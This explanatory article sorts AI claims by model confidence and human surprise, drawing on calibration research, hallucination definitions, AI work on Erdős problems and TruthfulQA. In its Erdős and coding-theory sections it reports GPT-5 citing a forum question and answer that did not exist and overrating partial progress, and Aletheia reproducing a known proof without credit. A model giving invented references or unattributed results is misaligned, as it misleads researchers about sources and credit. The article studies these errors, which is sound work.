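# Four combinations of model confidence and human surprise in AI claims

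## What do the two axes measure, and which claims fall where?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which small piece of text is likely to come next. People ask it questions, and its answers contain claims about subjects such as history, medicine or a high electricity bill. A reader can rate each claim on two axes before finding out whether it is true. Model confidence is how strongly the model holds to the claim. Human surprise is how improbable the claim seemed to a given group of people before the model made it.

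If a model answers "three" every time it is asked "How many hearts does an octopus have?", its confidence is high. The answer may astonish a child but not a marine biologist. It is true, but the model could be just as consistent, and the child just as astonished, if it were false. Truth is a third property, which has to be checked against a source such as a zoology book.

### Model confidence

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes three main ways to measure a model's confidence: the probability of its words, the agreement between its repeated answers, and the certainty stated in its answers. The formulas below follow *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025).

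Word probability comes straight from the way the model works. It handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token a probability in the light of what stands before it. For an answer of *m* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the score is the geometric mean:

confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36, or 0.6. Taking the root keeps a long answer from scoring low merely because it is long.

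An experimenter measures agreement by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and dividing the count of the most common answer by the number of tries. If nine of ten answers are "three" and one is "two", the score is 0.9. Semantic entropy, a related measure, tracks how widely the answers differ in meaning. Stated certainty is simpler to measure. The experimenter asks the model how sure it is, as a number, and "90% sure" counts as 0.9.

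The three scores can conflict on the same answer. A model might word one answer as "three", "3" or "it has three hearts". The probability is then split among the wordings, so each has a low probability score even though agreement is perfect. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) measured how often such conflicts occur by running three models on four sets of short questions and turning each score into a pass or a fail. On the wrong answers, the best agreement score and the best probability score gave opposite results 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

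Even one measure can give different readings for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already produced and varied only the text in front of them when reading off the token probabilities. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers and also asked for a probability. So the statement "the model was 73% confident" is incomplete without a description of how the confidence was measured.

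None of the three measures of confidence is clearly the best predictor of correctness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) used 50 hard science questions and found that correctness had a rank correlation of 0.31 with agreement, 0.21 with stated certainty and 0.19 with the probability the model gave to its own answer being true. With so few questions, these differences could easily be noise, and the stated numbers were usable on only 39 of the 50.

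Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to claims, about 90% of them are true. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error, where zero is a perfect score. To calculate it, they sort answers into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those differences.

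Ding's main experiment gives an example of a bad calibration score. He pooled runs by 53 computer science students, who asked OpenAI models each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option questions, the 2025 model GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time on average, but that answer was right on only 48% of the test cases. The calibration error was 0.41, the difference between the two figures. Even where at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was right only 52% of the time. Ding warns against treating agreement as a true probability, since with four options the most common answer must get at least a quarter of the votes regardless of the model's ability. That would explain a small excess of agreement over accuracy, but hardly one this large.

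Calibration can be judged only over a batch of claims. It also doesn't measure how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 60% for every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify the wrong answers. Researchers therefore separately report how often a right answer scores above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. In Kim and Kang's test, the prompt change raised this figure for token probability from 0.568 to 0.757 without changing the answers.

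### Human surprise, and why it differs from novelty

Surprise depends on who is judging. *Automating Creativity* (2024) ties it to the expectations of an evaluator, who may be the maker of a thing, its customer, or the machine itself. For claims from a model, three groups matter most: the person who asked the question, the specialists in the subject, and the whole field, meaning everyone who works on it. The octopus claim surprises the asker but not the specialists. A claim that surprises one specialist may be routine to a colleague, so "surprising to experts" is weaker than "surprising to the field".

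Improbable claims are not always surprising. *DeepCreativity* (2022) gives the example of ten equally likely events, each of which is improbable, though nobody is surprised when one of them happens. Similarly, a stranger's birthday has a chance of about one in 365 of falling on any given date, but no date is surprising. Surprise therefore depends on how a claim's probability compares with that of the answer people thought most likely. "The third of May" is unsurprising because no other date seemed more likely, whereas "three hearts" is surprising because people thought "one" was more likely.

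Surprise has several formal definitions. Shannon surprise depends on how improbable an observation was, and Bayesian surprise on how far the observation moves the observer's beliefs. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) also covers a "confidence corrected" version, which accounts for how sure the observer was beforehand. This is the observer's confidence, not that of a model whose claim the observer is judging.

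*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) applies the belief-shift idea in a system for automated research. A model judged each hypothesis true or false many times without the experimental results, then many times with them. The system recorded a surprise whenever the average judgement crossed the halfway line between true and false. Specialists reviewed more than 500 hypotheses and were surprised by 67% of the findings that the system had recorded as surprises. That is a decent match, but the other third did not surprise the specialists, which is reason enough to measure human surprise on humans.

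Surprise also depends on when it is measured, because a claim that would have astonished an expert at first could be partly expected after the expert reads related findings. In the follow-up by Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, experts in neuroscience and social science received 50 hypotheses each, together with the most similar findings from earlier in the same search. The experts changed their initial belief in 48% of cases in neuroscience and 52% in social science.

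A claim is novel if it has never been published, regardless of what the people judging it know or expect. Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, treat newness and surprise as separable, with neither implying the other. Their example of something new but unsurprising is a keyboard with its letters in a new order, which surprises nobody because everyone knows that letters can be rearranged. Conversely, the fact that an octopus has three hearts surprises most people who hear it, though it has been in textbooks for generations. Yang and Tuzhilin also adopt the creativity theorist Margaret Boden's distinction between what is new in all of history and what is new to one person. Only historical newness makes a claim novel in the sense used here.

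Some researchers already score newness and obviousness separately. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI judges with web search rated research ideas from 1 to 100 on both their distance from earlier work and whether a researcher would predictably have come up with them. An idea can be far from anything in print and still obvious. In practice, people's impressions of newness often match measured newness. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) includes a small test in which a person compared two models' answers to each of 149 questions and picked the more novel or creative one. The person's choice matched a computed distance from the training text 83% of the time. Both models had answered every question correctly, so the test doesn't cover novel claims that are false.

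### Four cells and eight cases

Confidence and surprise are both matters of degree, but splitting each into high and low gives a grid of four cells. A claim in the grid is "familiar", meaning low in surprise, if people had heard it before or would have guessed it.

| | Familiar to people | Surprising to people |
|---|---|---|
| **Model confident** | Confident rediscovery; imitative falsehood | Confident genuine novelty; confident new falsehood; rediscovery of a fact these people did not know |
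| **Model uncertain** | Uncertain guess | Uncertain guess |

A confident rediscovery is a true claim that the model makes confidently and that was already in the record or known to some people. An imitative falsehood is a false claim that a model makes because it is common in the text the model learned from. An uncertain guess is an answer the model gives even though its own signals show low confidence, and it may be right or wrong. A confident genuine novelty is a true claim that the model makes confidently, that surprises people, and that is not in the record.

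Each cell holds true claims and false ones, which makes eight cases.

| Model | People find the claim | Truth | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Familiar | True | "Bats hunt at night." |
| Confident | Familiar | False | "Bats are blind." |
| Confident | Surprising | True | "Your fish-tank heater, not your fridge, doubled the electricity bill." A plug-in meter confirms it. |
| Confident | Surprising | False | The same claim, in a home where the fridge was at fault. |
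| Uncertain | Familiar | True | "The village library is probably shut on Sundays." It is. |
| Uncertain | Familiar | False | The same claim about a library that opens on Sundays. |
| Uncertain | Surprising | True | "Your cough might come from your feather pillow." It does. |
| Uncertain | Surprising | False | The same suggestion to somebody who merely has a cold. |

In three of the four pairs, the sentence is identical and only the house, library or patient differs. The model's confidence and people's reactions to the claim can also be the same in both halves of a pair, so someone has to check the facts to tell the two cases apart, for example by plugging in a meter or going to the library.

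Some of the four named kinds of claim can fall in more than one cell, depending on who is listening. Confident rediscovery falls in two, since the octopus claim is familiar to biologists but surprising to children. When it surprises the listener, it shares a cell with genuine novelty, because both are confident, surprising and true, and only a search of the written record can tell them apart. Imitative falsehoods can also fall in more than one cell. The myth that people swallow spiders in their sleep is old, but it will surprise someone who has never heard it.

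The uncertain guess covers the whole bottom row. An uncertain claim that is surprising and true, like the one about the feather pillow, has no separate name, though it may be very useful to the person with the cough and is easy to discard along with the bad guesses. The four kinds also leave out the confident new falsehood, a claim that is confident and surprising but false. This is the most awkward case in the grid because it can look exactly like a discovery on both axes. A more mundane omission is a claim that is confident, true and novel but surprises no one, such as a model's correct product of two twelve-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before. It is neither a rediscovery nor a genuine novelty in the sense above.

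The grid has no known inventor and is best treated as a way to sort claims. Some published schemes are similar. Chauhan's DECK combines agreement across repeated answers with token probability to define four types of error. An "entrenched" error is the same wrong answer every time, with high probability; a "knotted" error is the same wrong answer with low probability. "Drift" and "confabulation" are the corresponding types in which the wrong answer changes from one try to the next. Both axes describe the model. Chauhan sets the cutoff on each where it best separates right answers from wrong ones in his data, so the line between "confident" and "uncertain" is a choice and could be drawn elsewhere. *HACK* (2025) sorts errors by the model's certainty and by whether it has the correct knowledge. Neither scheme includes human expectation.

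### Where "hallucination" fits

The common word for a false claim from a model is "hallucination", but people use it for several parts of the table. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, applies it to "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", which makes confidence part of the definition. Other definitions leave confidence out, and some do not depend on whether the claim is false.

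*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives an example of how definitions of hallucination can conflict. A user gives the model a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks for his address, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is correct about the world but wrong according to the passage. The paper proposes that all the definitions share a core, an inaccurate model of some world that shows in the output, and differ over which world counts. Two 2024 reviews, both cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), had already found that the term was defined inconsistently. One looked at definitions across fourteen bibliographic databases. The other covered 103 publications and 171 practitioners, and also found a gap between what researchers mean by the word and what affected users experience.

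*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed count. It classifies the definition of "hallucination" in each of the 91 papers on text models that had the word in their titles and appeared at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025.

| What counts as a hallucination | Share of the 91 papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error, whatever the confidence | 40% |
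| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a supplied text | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4% |

The largest group's definition of hallucination covers all four false cases in the table, including the uncertain remark about the library. The next largest group's definition covers only the two confident ones. The remaining definitions do not match the table's categories, because even a true claim can meet them by departing from a supplied text, as the Holmes reply did.

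Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Of these, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so in their own work. The sample is small and the authors chose whether to take part, so the exact percentages (95.8 and 16.7) deserve little weight, but the gap between them is hard to attribute to chance.

The paper recommends reserving the word for confident errors. It counts a response as confident if it doesn't explicitly express doubt. This is looser than any of the three measures described earlier, because a flat statement counts as confident even if its tokens had low probability and the next five tries would have come out differently. Which errors count as confident also depends on the instructions. Kim and colleagues took questions that two fairly small models had answered wrongly and asked them again in many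 wordings and under several instructions. For 36% of these questions, the models never got the answer right and never expressed doubt. When the researchers added one instruction that allowed "I don't know", the share fell to 4%, and most of the difference went into a separate class for expressed uncertainty. Many of the errors had seemed confident only because the prompt hadn't allowed for doubt.

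Researchers also use "confabulation", the term some of them prefer, in conflicting ways. Chauhan, following earlier work on semantic entropy, uses it for wrong answers that vary from one try to the next and have low probability. Kim and colleagues use it for wrong answers that persist through every rewording with no expression of doubt, which is close to what Chauhan calls entrenched.

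## When is a confident claim only a rediscovery?

Telling a surprising rediscovery from a new result requires searching the written record, which can be hard. Some of the best-documented cases come from mathematics, where a proof can settle whether a claim is true, and the remaining doubt is whether someone found it earlier.

### Ten problems listed as open

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, scattered his unsolved questions through more than a thousand papers. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one "open" or "solved". By the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open.

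That autumn Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page for Problem 339. The problem comes from a 100-page paper that has been cited roughly 700 times, so a person looking for an answer would have hundreds of later papers to search. GPT-5 Pro found a published solution on the first try. According to Scientific American, Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and the two looked for more.

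*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to or screenshot of each problem labelled "open" and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the label. They ran many searches in parallel and had GPT-5 filter the answers. This turned up published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten more. The references were generally accurate. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 presented a false reference as a solution, though it sometimes overrated partial progress.

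eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces how the public account went wrong within days. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" Problem 339 (the quotation marks are his) by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke followed with ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

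Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He said GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about, and "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that the original post then disappeared and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologized. Weil also co-authored the paper by Bubeck and colleagues, which came out a month later and correctly describes the ten solutions as previously published.

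The Decoder blames the ambiguous phrase "found solutions", which can mean either working out a proof or locating an existing one. In each case, GPT-5's claim that a certain paper solved a certain problem was true, and its confidence was justified. People added the separate claim that nobody had solved the problem before, based on a label that recorded what one man had read.

The label "open" was still a fair record of what people expected. Bubeck and colleagues say it roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed. Their examples show why such a search could fail. The solution to Problem 515 follows from a 1984 paper on a more general question, which mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. A 1961 paper solved Problem 1043 in a side remark between two theorems, which even the standard review of the paper omits. Most of the work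 behind the remark is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

A model can also find part of an answer and derive the rest. Erdős Problem 750 asks for a network in which every piece contains a large group of points with no links among them. GPT-5 found a 1982 paper about a slightly different structure, made of two such groups, and pointed out that the larger group gives a partial answer to the problem. The step is easy, but as far as Bubeck and colleagues know, GPT-5 supplied it without a source.

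### A proof without its source

GPT-5 named its sources in the October cases, but Bubeck and colleagues also include a case from the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan in which it didn't. They had wondered for years about the smallest number of checks needed for a type of error-correcting code defined on a network of *n* points. A simple random construction shows that about *n* checks are enough.

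GPT-5 first argued that *n* was also the true answer. Its proofs had errors, and one reply cited a web forum question from one of the two researchers, and an answer to it, neither of which existed. When the researchers objected, GPT-5 produced an elegant and correct proof that the code needs at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down. The researchers then found a construction that uses exactly this many, so a network of ten points needs five checks.

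The researchers were excited to have settled the question, until they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same answer almost three years earlier. GPT-5's proof of the lower limit was the same as Alon's. The source could be found, since GPT-5 Pro gave the right answer and named Alon's paper in a fresh conversation. But the paper never came up in the first conversation.

For his own test, Bubeck instead picked a paper that was too new to be in GPT-5's training data. It was about gradient descent, a standard method for finding the minimum of a function in small steps. The paper's first version proved a property for step sizes up to 1/*L*, where *L* describes how sharply the function can bend. The second version raised the limit to 1.75/*L*, the highest possible. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the result. It proved the property up to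 1.5/*L* in under 18 minutes.

Humans had already published a stronger result, so this too was a rediscovery, but it is much harder to explain as recall. The paper was too recent for the model to recall, the reasoning log contained no web search, and the proof differed from the one in the paper's second version. With Alon's result, the older paper and identical proof suggest copying.

### Google DeepMind's sweep of 700 problems

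*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic test. From 2 to 9 December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's site. The agent includes a verifier, which reads a proposed solution written in ordinary mathematical prose and judges whether it is correct. The verifier accepted 212 of the 700 answers.

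Mathematicians then graded the answers. Most of the graders in the first round did not specialize in the problem they were grading, so they worked quickly and passed 27 candidates to a smaller group of experts. Those experts consulted people outside the group when a solution was correct but might not be new. Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, for instance because the question was open-ended.

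| Outcome | Answers | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Of these, correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |
| Of these, apparently new | 4 | 2% |

Passing the verifier stands in for model confidence here. The verifier is the agent's own checking step, and it gives a yes-or-no verdict without a probability. A calibration error therefore can't be calculated from it, but more than two-thirds of the graded answers that passed were wrong. The team did not have time to grade all 700 answers, and the published counts don't show how many correct answers the verifier rejected.

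Fifty answers were correct only for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, and that reading often made the problem trivial. The cause was usually a technical term with two valid meanings, because nobody had given Aletheia the conventions used on Bloom's site. In other cases, the problem as stated on the site or by Erdős himself was incomplete. For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial question that matched Erdős's wording in a 1995 paper, but outside experts then pointed out that the wording was flawed.

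The five mathematicians who graded the original answer to Problem 1051 disagreed even about whether it was correct. Four accepted it, and the fifth objected that it skipped an important step by appealing to "standard" theorems. They debated it and never agreed, and the team eventually published the output of a different run for that problem.

The 13 meaningful successes fall into three groups:

| Result | Problems | Count |
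|---|---|---|
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 652, 654, 1040, 1051 | 4 |
| Independent rediscovery | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | 4 |
| Solution located in the literature | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

In a rediscovery, Aletheia produced its own correct solution and people later found one already in print. In the last group, as in October, Aletheia itself identified the published answer. Problems 654 and 1040 count as only partly new, because each contains more than one question and Aletheia answered just one of them.

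### Why nine new results became four

At one point the team believed that nine of the solutions were new. That number fell as the team checked the literature, again when it sent the solutions privately to outside experts, and again after publication. Feng and colleagues attribute every drop to the difficulty of sorting out the literature, and none to a mathematical error. Working out whether the solutions were new and what the problems were intended to mean took longer than any other part of the project.

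Problem 935 was the last to be reclassified as a rediscovery. After the paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that the question was almost identical to part of Problem 367. He had posted the same construction as Aletheia's on that problem's page on 20 November 2025. The team checked the logs and found that Aletheia had not opened the page, and the comment was too recent to be in the underlying model's training data. So Aletheia had very probably worked out the answer itself, even though the answer wasn't new. The reclassification changed the totals from five new and eight old to four new and nine old, though the earlier figures still circulate.

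Problem 397 is simple enough to check by computer. The central binomial coefficient of *m* is the number of ways to choose *m* things out of 2*m*: for *m* = 1, 2, 3 and 4 it is 2, 6, 20 and 70. Erdős and a co-author asked whether there are only finitely many pairs of lists, with no number used twice, whose coefficients multiply to the same total. Aletheia gave a recipe for infinitely many. Its first pair is 3, 4, 50 and 2, 6, 49. Writing *C*(*m*) for the coefficient,

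20 × 70 × *C*(50) = 6 × 924 × *C*(49)

Later, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof system from the company Harmonic, together produced the same recipe. Someone then noticed that the question was essentially one from the 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One poster on a forum about the test had called it "too easy". Two AI efforts had therefore reached the same true answer to a problem marked open, but neither their agreement nor the proof showed that the problem had already appeared on a test.

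The case of Problem 1089 is more suspicious. Erdős wanted to know how the number of points needed to guarantee at least *n* different distances between them grows with the dimension *d* of the space. In a plane, the corners of an equilateral triangle are all the same distance apart, but any four points produce at least two distances. Aletheia proved that, for *n* of at least 2, the required number of points divided by *d*^(*n*−1) approaches 1/(*n*−1)! as *d* increases.

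Bannai and Bannai had answered the question in an offhand remark in 1981, apparently without realizing that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia does not open that paper anywhere in its log, but it mentions the 1983 sequel, which has nearly the same title and authors, many times. Feng and colleagues therefore call the solution a very likely case of "subconscious" plagiarism.

They use the phrase to mean that a model reproduces something it absorbed in training without giving the source. It is a metaphor and implies no intent to deceive. The team can use its logs to check that an agent did not look up a solution during the run, but not whether the solution, or a summary of it in another text, shaped the model months earlier. An "independent rediscovery" may therefore still have drawn on the known source, except in a case such as Problem 935, where the dates rule that out.

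Whether the model copied a known result or derived it independently matters for judging the model's ability and for crediting the original authors, but a result already on record isn't new in either case. A formal proof checker, which tests each logical step by computer, can't show whether a result is new or whether the model copied it, because it checks only that the statement follows.

### Why rediscoveries are so common here

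On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved entirely by itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that within hours another user pointed to a solution in a paper that Erdős himself had published in 1977. Feng and colleagues note that this paper is older than the question. Aletheia had already found the paper and cited it in the last line of its answer. Barreto said that he had now "fallen for this twice" and asked the site's members to search the literature harder.

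Feng and colleagues have seldom seen results by human mathematicians turn out to be redundant in this way. They suggest that many of the AI solutions are so simple that they would have attracted no attention if a person had found them. A mathematician who finds such a solution may put it in a remark, as Bannai and Bannai did, or not write it down. The team thinks it plausible that people had already discovered all four AI solutions that still seem new, and it treats four as an upper limit. Its experts think that none of the four would make a research paper by itself and that some are at the level of student exercises. The team makes a tentative exception for Problem 1051, which has somewhat broader interest and later grew into a paper.

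So a problem may be labeled open because people tried and failed to solve it, or only because few people tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which proposes a set of the hardest remaining problems as a test for AI, also says that many of the problems AI had already solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. It lists three exceptions, all famous problems on which mathematicians had published many papers and partial results. An earlier solution to a famous problem is much less likely to have gone unnoticed, because many specialists would have recognized it.

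All of this limits how far the Erdős cases generalize. Bloom's list collects questions whose answers may be lost in the literature, so it is bound to produce more rediscoveries than a list of problems that specialists work on every day. The sweep's ratio of nine old results to four new ones applies to that list in December 2025, and is weak evidence of how often a model's confident claims in medicine or history are old.

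### What the community register counts

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public register of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, counted its entries in two ways. One count includes each problem once per category, while the other includes every row, so a problem with two entries in a category counts twice. They consulted the register on 4 September 2026, when its latest data were from 30 June.

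| Category in the register | Distinct problems | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search | 77 | 84 |
| AI solution building on the literature | 37 | 38 |
| AI solution alongside the literature | 24 | 25 |

The first category covers finds like those from October. The last category is the closest to independent rediscovery. The three numbers cannot be added together because the same problem may appear in more than one category.

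They are not success rates either. Jiang and colleagues point out that the register doesn't count failed attempts, that its editors choose what to include, and that it mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. An entry can also change category when someone finds earlier work. In DeepMind's sweep, every change was from new to old. Changes should generally tend to go that way, because a search can find an earlier solution but can't prove that none exists. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) concedes that an earlier solution to that problem may exist, even though a forum user with a good record of finding older sources found none.

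### Results that people knew but had not published

A claim can be unpublished but already known to someone. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, gives an example in the collection by Bubeck and colleagues. He showed GPT-5 Pro unpublished data on immune cells briefly treated with 2-DG, a compound that blocks their use of sugar. GPT-5 Pro predicted that a short dose during the manufacture of CAR-T cells, immune cells engineered to attack cancer, would make them better at killing their targets. His laboratory had already observed this effect but had not published it.

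The best-known case of this kind involves the AI co-scientist, a system of Gemini-based agents that Google announced in February 2025 to propose and rank scientific hypotheses. A group at Imperial College London under José Penadés had spent years studying how the same small package of DNA could turn up in many different species of bacteria. These packages build their own protein shells but need tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to get into a new cell. The group's experiments, then unpublished, had shown that the packages take tails from different phages, which lets them enter different bacteria. The researchers gave the co-scientist the question without the answer. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was the one they had confirmed.

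Google presented this as an independent match with an unpublished discovery. Penadés told the BBC that he had written to ask the company whether it had access to his computer, and that it did not. He already believed the hypothesis and was amazed that a machine had produced it, so his astonishment differs from human surprise in the sense used here.

The following month, *New Scientist* reported that the material given to the system included a 2023 paper from the same group, which already showed that these packages take tails from phages. The group had not yet published how widely the packages could do so. Penadés said that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together. If that is right, the final hypothesis had not been published, but it was closer to published work than the first reports implied.

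A confident claim can be a rediscovery to some people and new to others. The co-scientist's hypothesis was familiar to the Imperial group, but it was true, unpublished and surprising to other microbiologists. If the group had never mentioned its experiments, nobody outside could have told the hypothesis apart from a first discovery, even with a perfect search of the written record.

The co-scientist's match was informative because the researchers had held back their latest findings. If the researchers had entered those findings with their question, a confident answer that repeated them would have been weak evidence of discovery. Readers could not have determined from journals how much the system had contributed. They would have needed dated records of what the group entered and what the system returned.

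## Why do models confidently repeat falsehoods that people believe?

A confident rediscovery repeats something true that was already in circulation. An imitative falsehood arises in much the same way, except that the text the model learned from was wrong. A model that has read often enough that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck may say so when asked what happens if you break one.

### From common claim to confident answer

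A language model is first trained to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. For each token in a passage, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The penalty is small if that probability was 90% and large if it was 1%. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

Suppose that a share *q* of the passages that answer some question give a myth, and the rest give the correct answer. If the model gives the myth a probability of *p*, its average penalty is

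−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The formula does not depend on which answer is true, so if 90% of the passages contain the myth, the model does best by giving the myth a probability of 0.9.

Repeated sampling then usually returns the myth. The rate depends on the temperature *T*, a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model gives the myth in nine tries out of ten on average. At 0.5, which many experimenters use, 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, and after rescaling the myth has a probability of almost 0.99. The chance that fifteen tries all give the myth is then about 83%, compared with 21% at a temperature of 1. Word probability and agreement are both high, and the model is in one sense well calibrated, because it has correctly estimated what people write.

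The example simplifies real cases by allowing only two one-token answers and ignoring context. A model can learn that medical textbooks and online forums give different answers to the same question. Developers also train models further after pretraining, often to reward correct answers, which can lower a myth's probability.

### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" in *TruthfulQA*, which presents a test of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They define it as a false answer that has a high likelihood on the text the model was trained to predict. A model that learns this text better should therefore be more likely to repeat a common myth. They contrast this with arithmetic mistakes, such as when GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered 14812 for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. Better learning should make such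 mistakes rarer, because hardly anyone has written down that wrong product.

This definition requires only that people write the falsehood often, whether or not they believe it. For example, when asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 named the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction.

Lin and colleagues wrote all the questions to be ones that some people would answer falsely. They tested a first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and removed the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. With that experience, they wrote 380 more without testing them first. They graded the answers by hand. Any answer that asserted nothing false counted as true, even "No comment", so they separately recorded whether each answer was informative.

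| | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, with the best prompt | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |

The human score comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. GPT-3's score is weak evidence of how often it repeated myths in ordinary use, because more than half of the questions had passed a filter designed to find its weak points.

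The finding that attracted the most attention was that larger models were less truthful within most model families. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked about smashing a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that seven years of bad luck would follow.

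Small models did better partly because they gave less informative answers than larger models. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version, where models could not avoid the question. No model did significantly better than random guessing in that version.

The questions' odd wording might also have confused the models. To test this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question, which kept its form but turned it into ordinary trivia. Larger models answered these versions better than smaller ones did. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores, and GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend as GPT-3 even though nobody had filtered the questions against it. These results are good evidence that imitation caused many of the errors, though Lin and colleagues concede that the questions could trigger some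 subtler weakness in how the models handle meaning.

We can't assume that the finding about model size applies to assistants in 2026. The models in the main test had mostly been trained only to predict text, and Lin and colleagues expected further training to help more than size alone. Several models released soon afterwards did better but still scored well below the human. A high score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because the questions and reference answers have been public since 2021 and could have been in its training data.

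### Confident errors by a model that can give the right answer

A confident error can occur even when the myth isn't the only answer the model has learned. *HACK*, the scheme that sorts errors by certainty and knowledge, gives a name to each of the four combinations:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has the correct knowledge** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Model lacks it** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

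The name "uninformed guess" is misleading given the terms defined earlier. It refers to a wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence, whereas an uncertain guess has low confidence and may be right. Wrong uncertain guesses belong in the right-hand column.

Many imitative falsehoods would count as uninformed guesses, because *HACK* includes memorized wrong information in that category. The category also includes plausible details that the model made up, so it does not isolate imitation. An imitative falsehood could instead be a certainty misalignment, if the model answers a plain question correctly but repeats the myth when the wording changes.

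*HACK* tests whether a model "knows" an answer by asking it each question six times. One answer uses the most probable token at every step, and the other five are sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer if all six match the reference answer exactly, and as lacking the knowledge if none do. *HACK* excludes the questions in between, which make up less than 6% of the total.

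They applied this test to three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using two large sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model knew about two-thirds of the answers in TriviaQA and about a third in Natural Questions. The researchers then added text before the questions whose answers the model knew, such as a hesitant request for help or an instruction to be accurate. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" it named the Arctic fox. Such errors affected 3.7% to 13.9% of the questions whose answers the model knew, depending on the model, the questions and the added text.

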